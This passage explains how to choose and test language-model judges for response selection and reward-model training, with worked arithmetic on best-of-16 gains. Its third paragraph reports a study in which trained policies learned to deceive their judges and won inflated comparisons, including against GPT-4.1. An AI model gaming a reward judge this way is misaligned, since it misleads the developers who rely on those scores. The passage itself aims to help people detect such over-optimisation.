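In their March 2026 experiment, Liu and colleagues found the opposite ranking. They used gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model, as the standard and trained policies on general requests. After fine-tuning, the reasoning and answer-only judges agreed with the standard about equally on stored responses. But policies trained with answer-only judges soon showed over-optimisation, while those trained with reasoning judges scored very highly with gpt-oss-120b.

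In each study, the judge that worked better for training was the same kind as the standard. This may not be a coincidence, because Liu and colleagues found that reasoning judges had this advantage only if they learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, and Gold had no written reasoning to learn from. The results may therefore show which judges best imitate a particular standard, rather than which lead to better writing.

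The high scores in the March study were also misleading. Liu and colleagues read the responses and found that the policies had learned to deceive the judges instead of answering well. The same deception worked on GPT-4.1, the usual judge for Arena-Hard, where an 8-billion-parameter policy won about 90% of creative writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. A high score from a second language model is therefore not enough to confirm that a policy has improved.

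### What to measure before using a judge

When a judge will be used to choose among several responses, a good benchmark score is enough to shortlist it. The final test should use the developer's own prompts and policy, with as many responses per prompt as the finished system will generate. Suppose a random response is correct 40% of the time, at least one of 16 is correct on 80% of prompts, and the judge's pick is correct on 64%. Using the judge then adds 24 percentage points out of a possible 40, or 60% of the possible gain. Repeating the calculation for 2, 4, 8 and 16 responses shows whether larger samples still help.

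For training, the first measurements need only a few hundred of the policy's own responses, with labels from people or a reliable checker:

- accuracy on those responses, including the score in the weakest domain
- reward variance, after putting the candidates' rewards on the same scale
- for a reasoning judge, how often a correct verdict comes with unsound reasons

None of these benchmarks replaces a short training run. It's worth trying at least two judges, including one from the policy's own model family, and an earlier checkpoint of any judge the developer has trained. People should rate samples from several points in each run without knowing which judge was used, and look for repeated openings and other tricks that might raise the reward. If their ratings fall while the reward rises, the developer should return to the policy's last checkpoint before the fall and retest the judge on samples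 from when the ratings fell.
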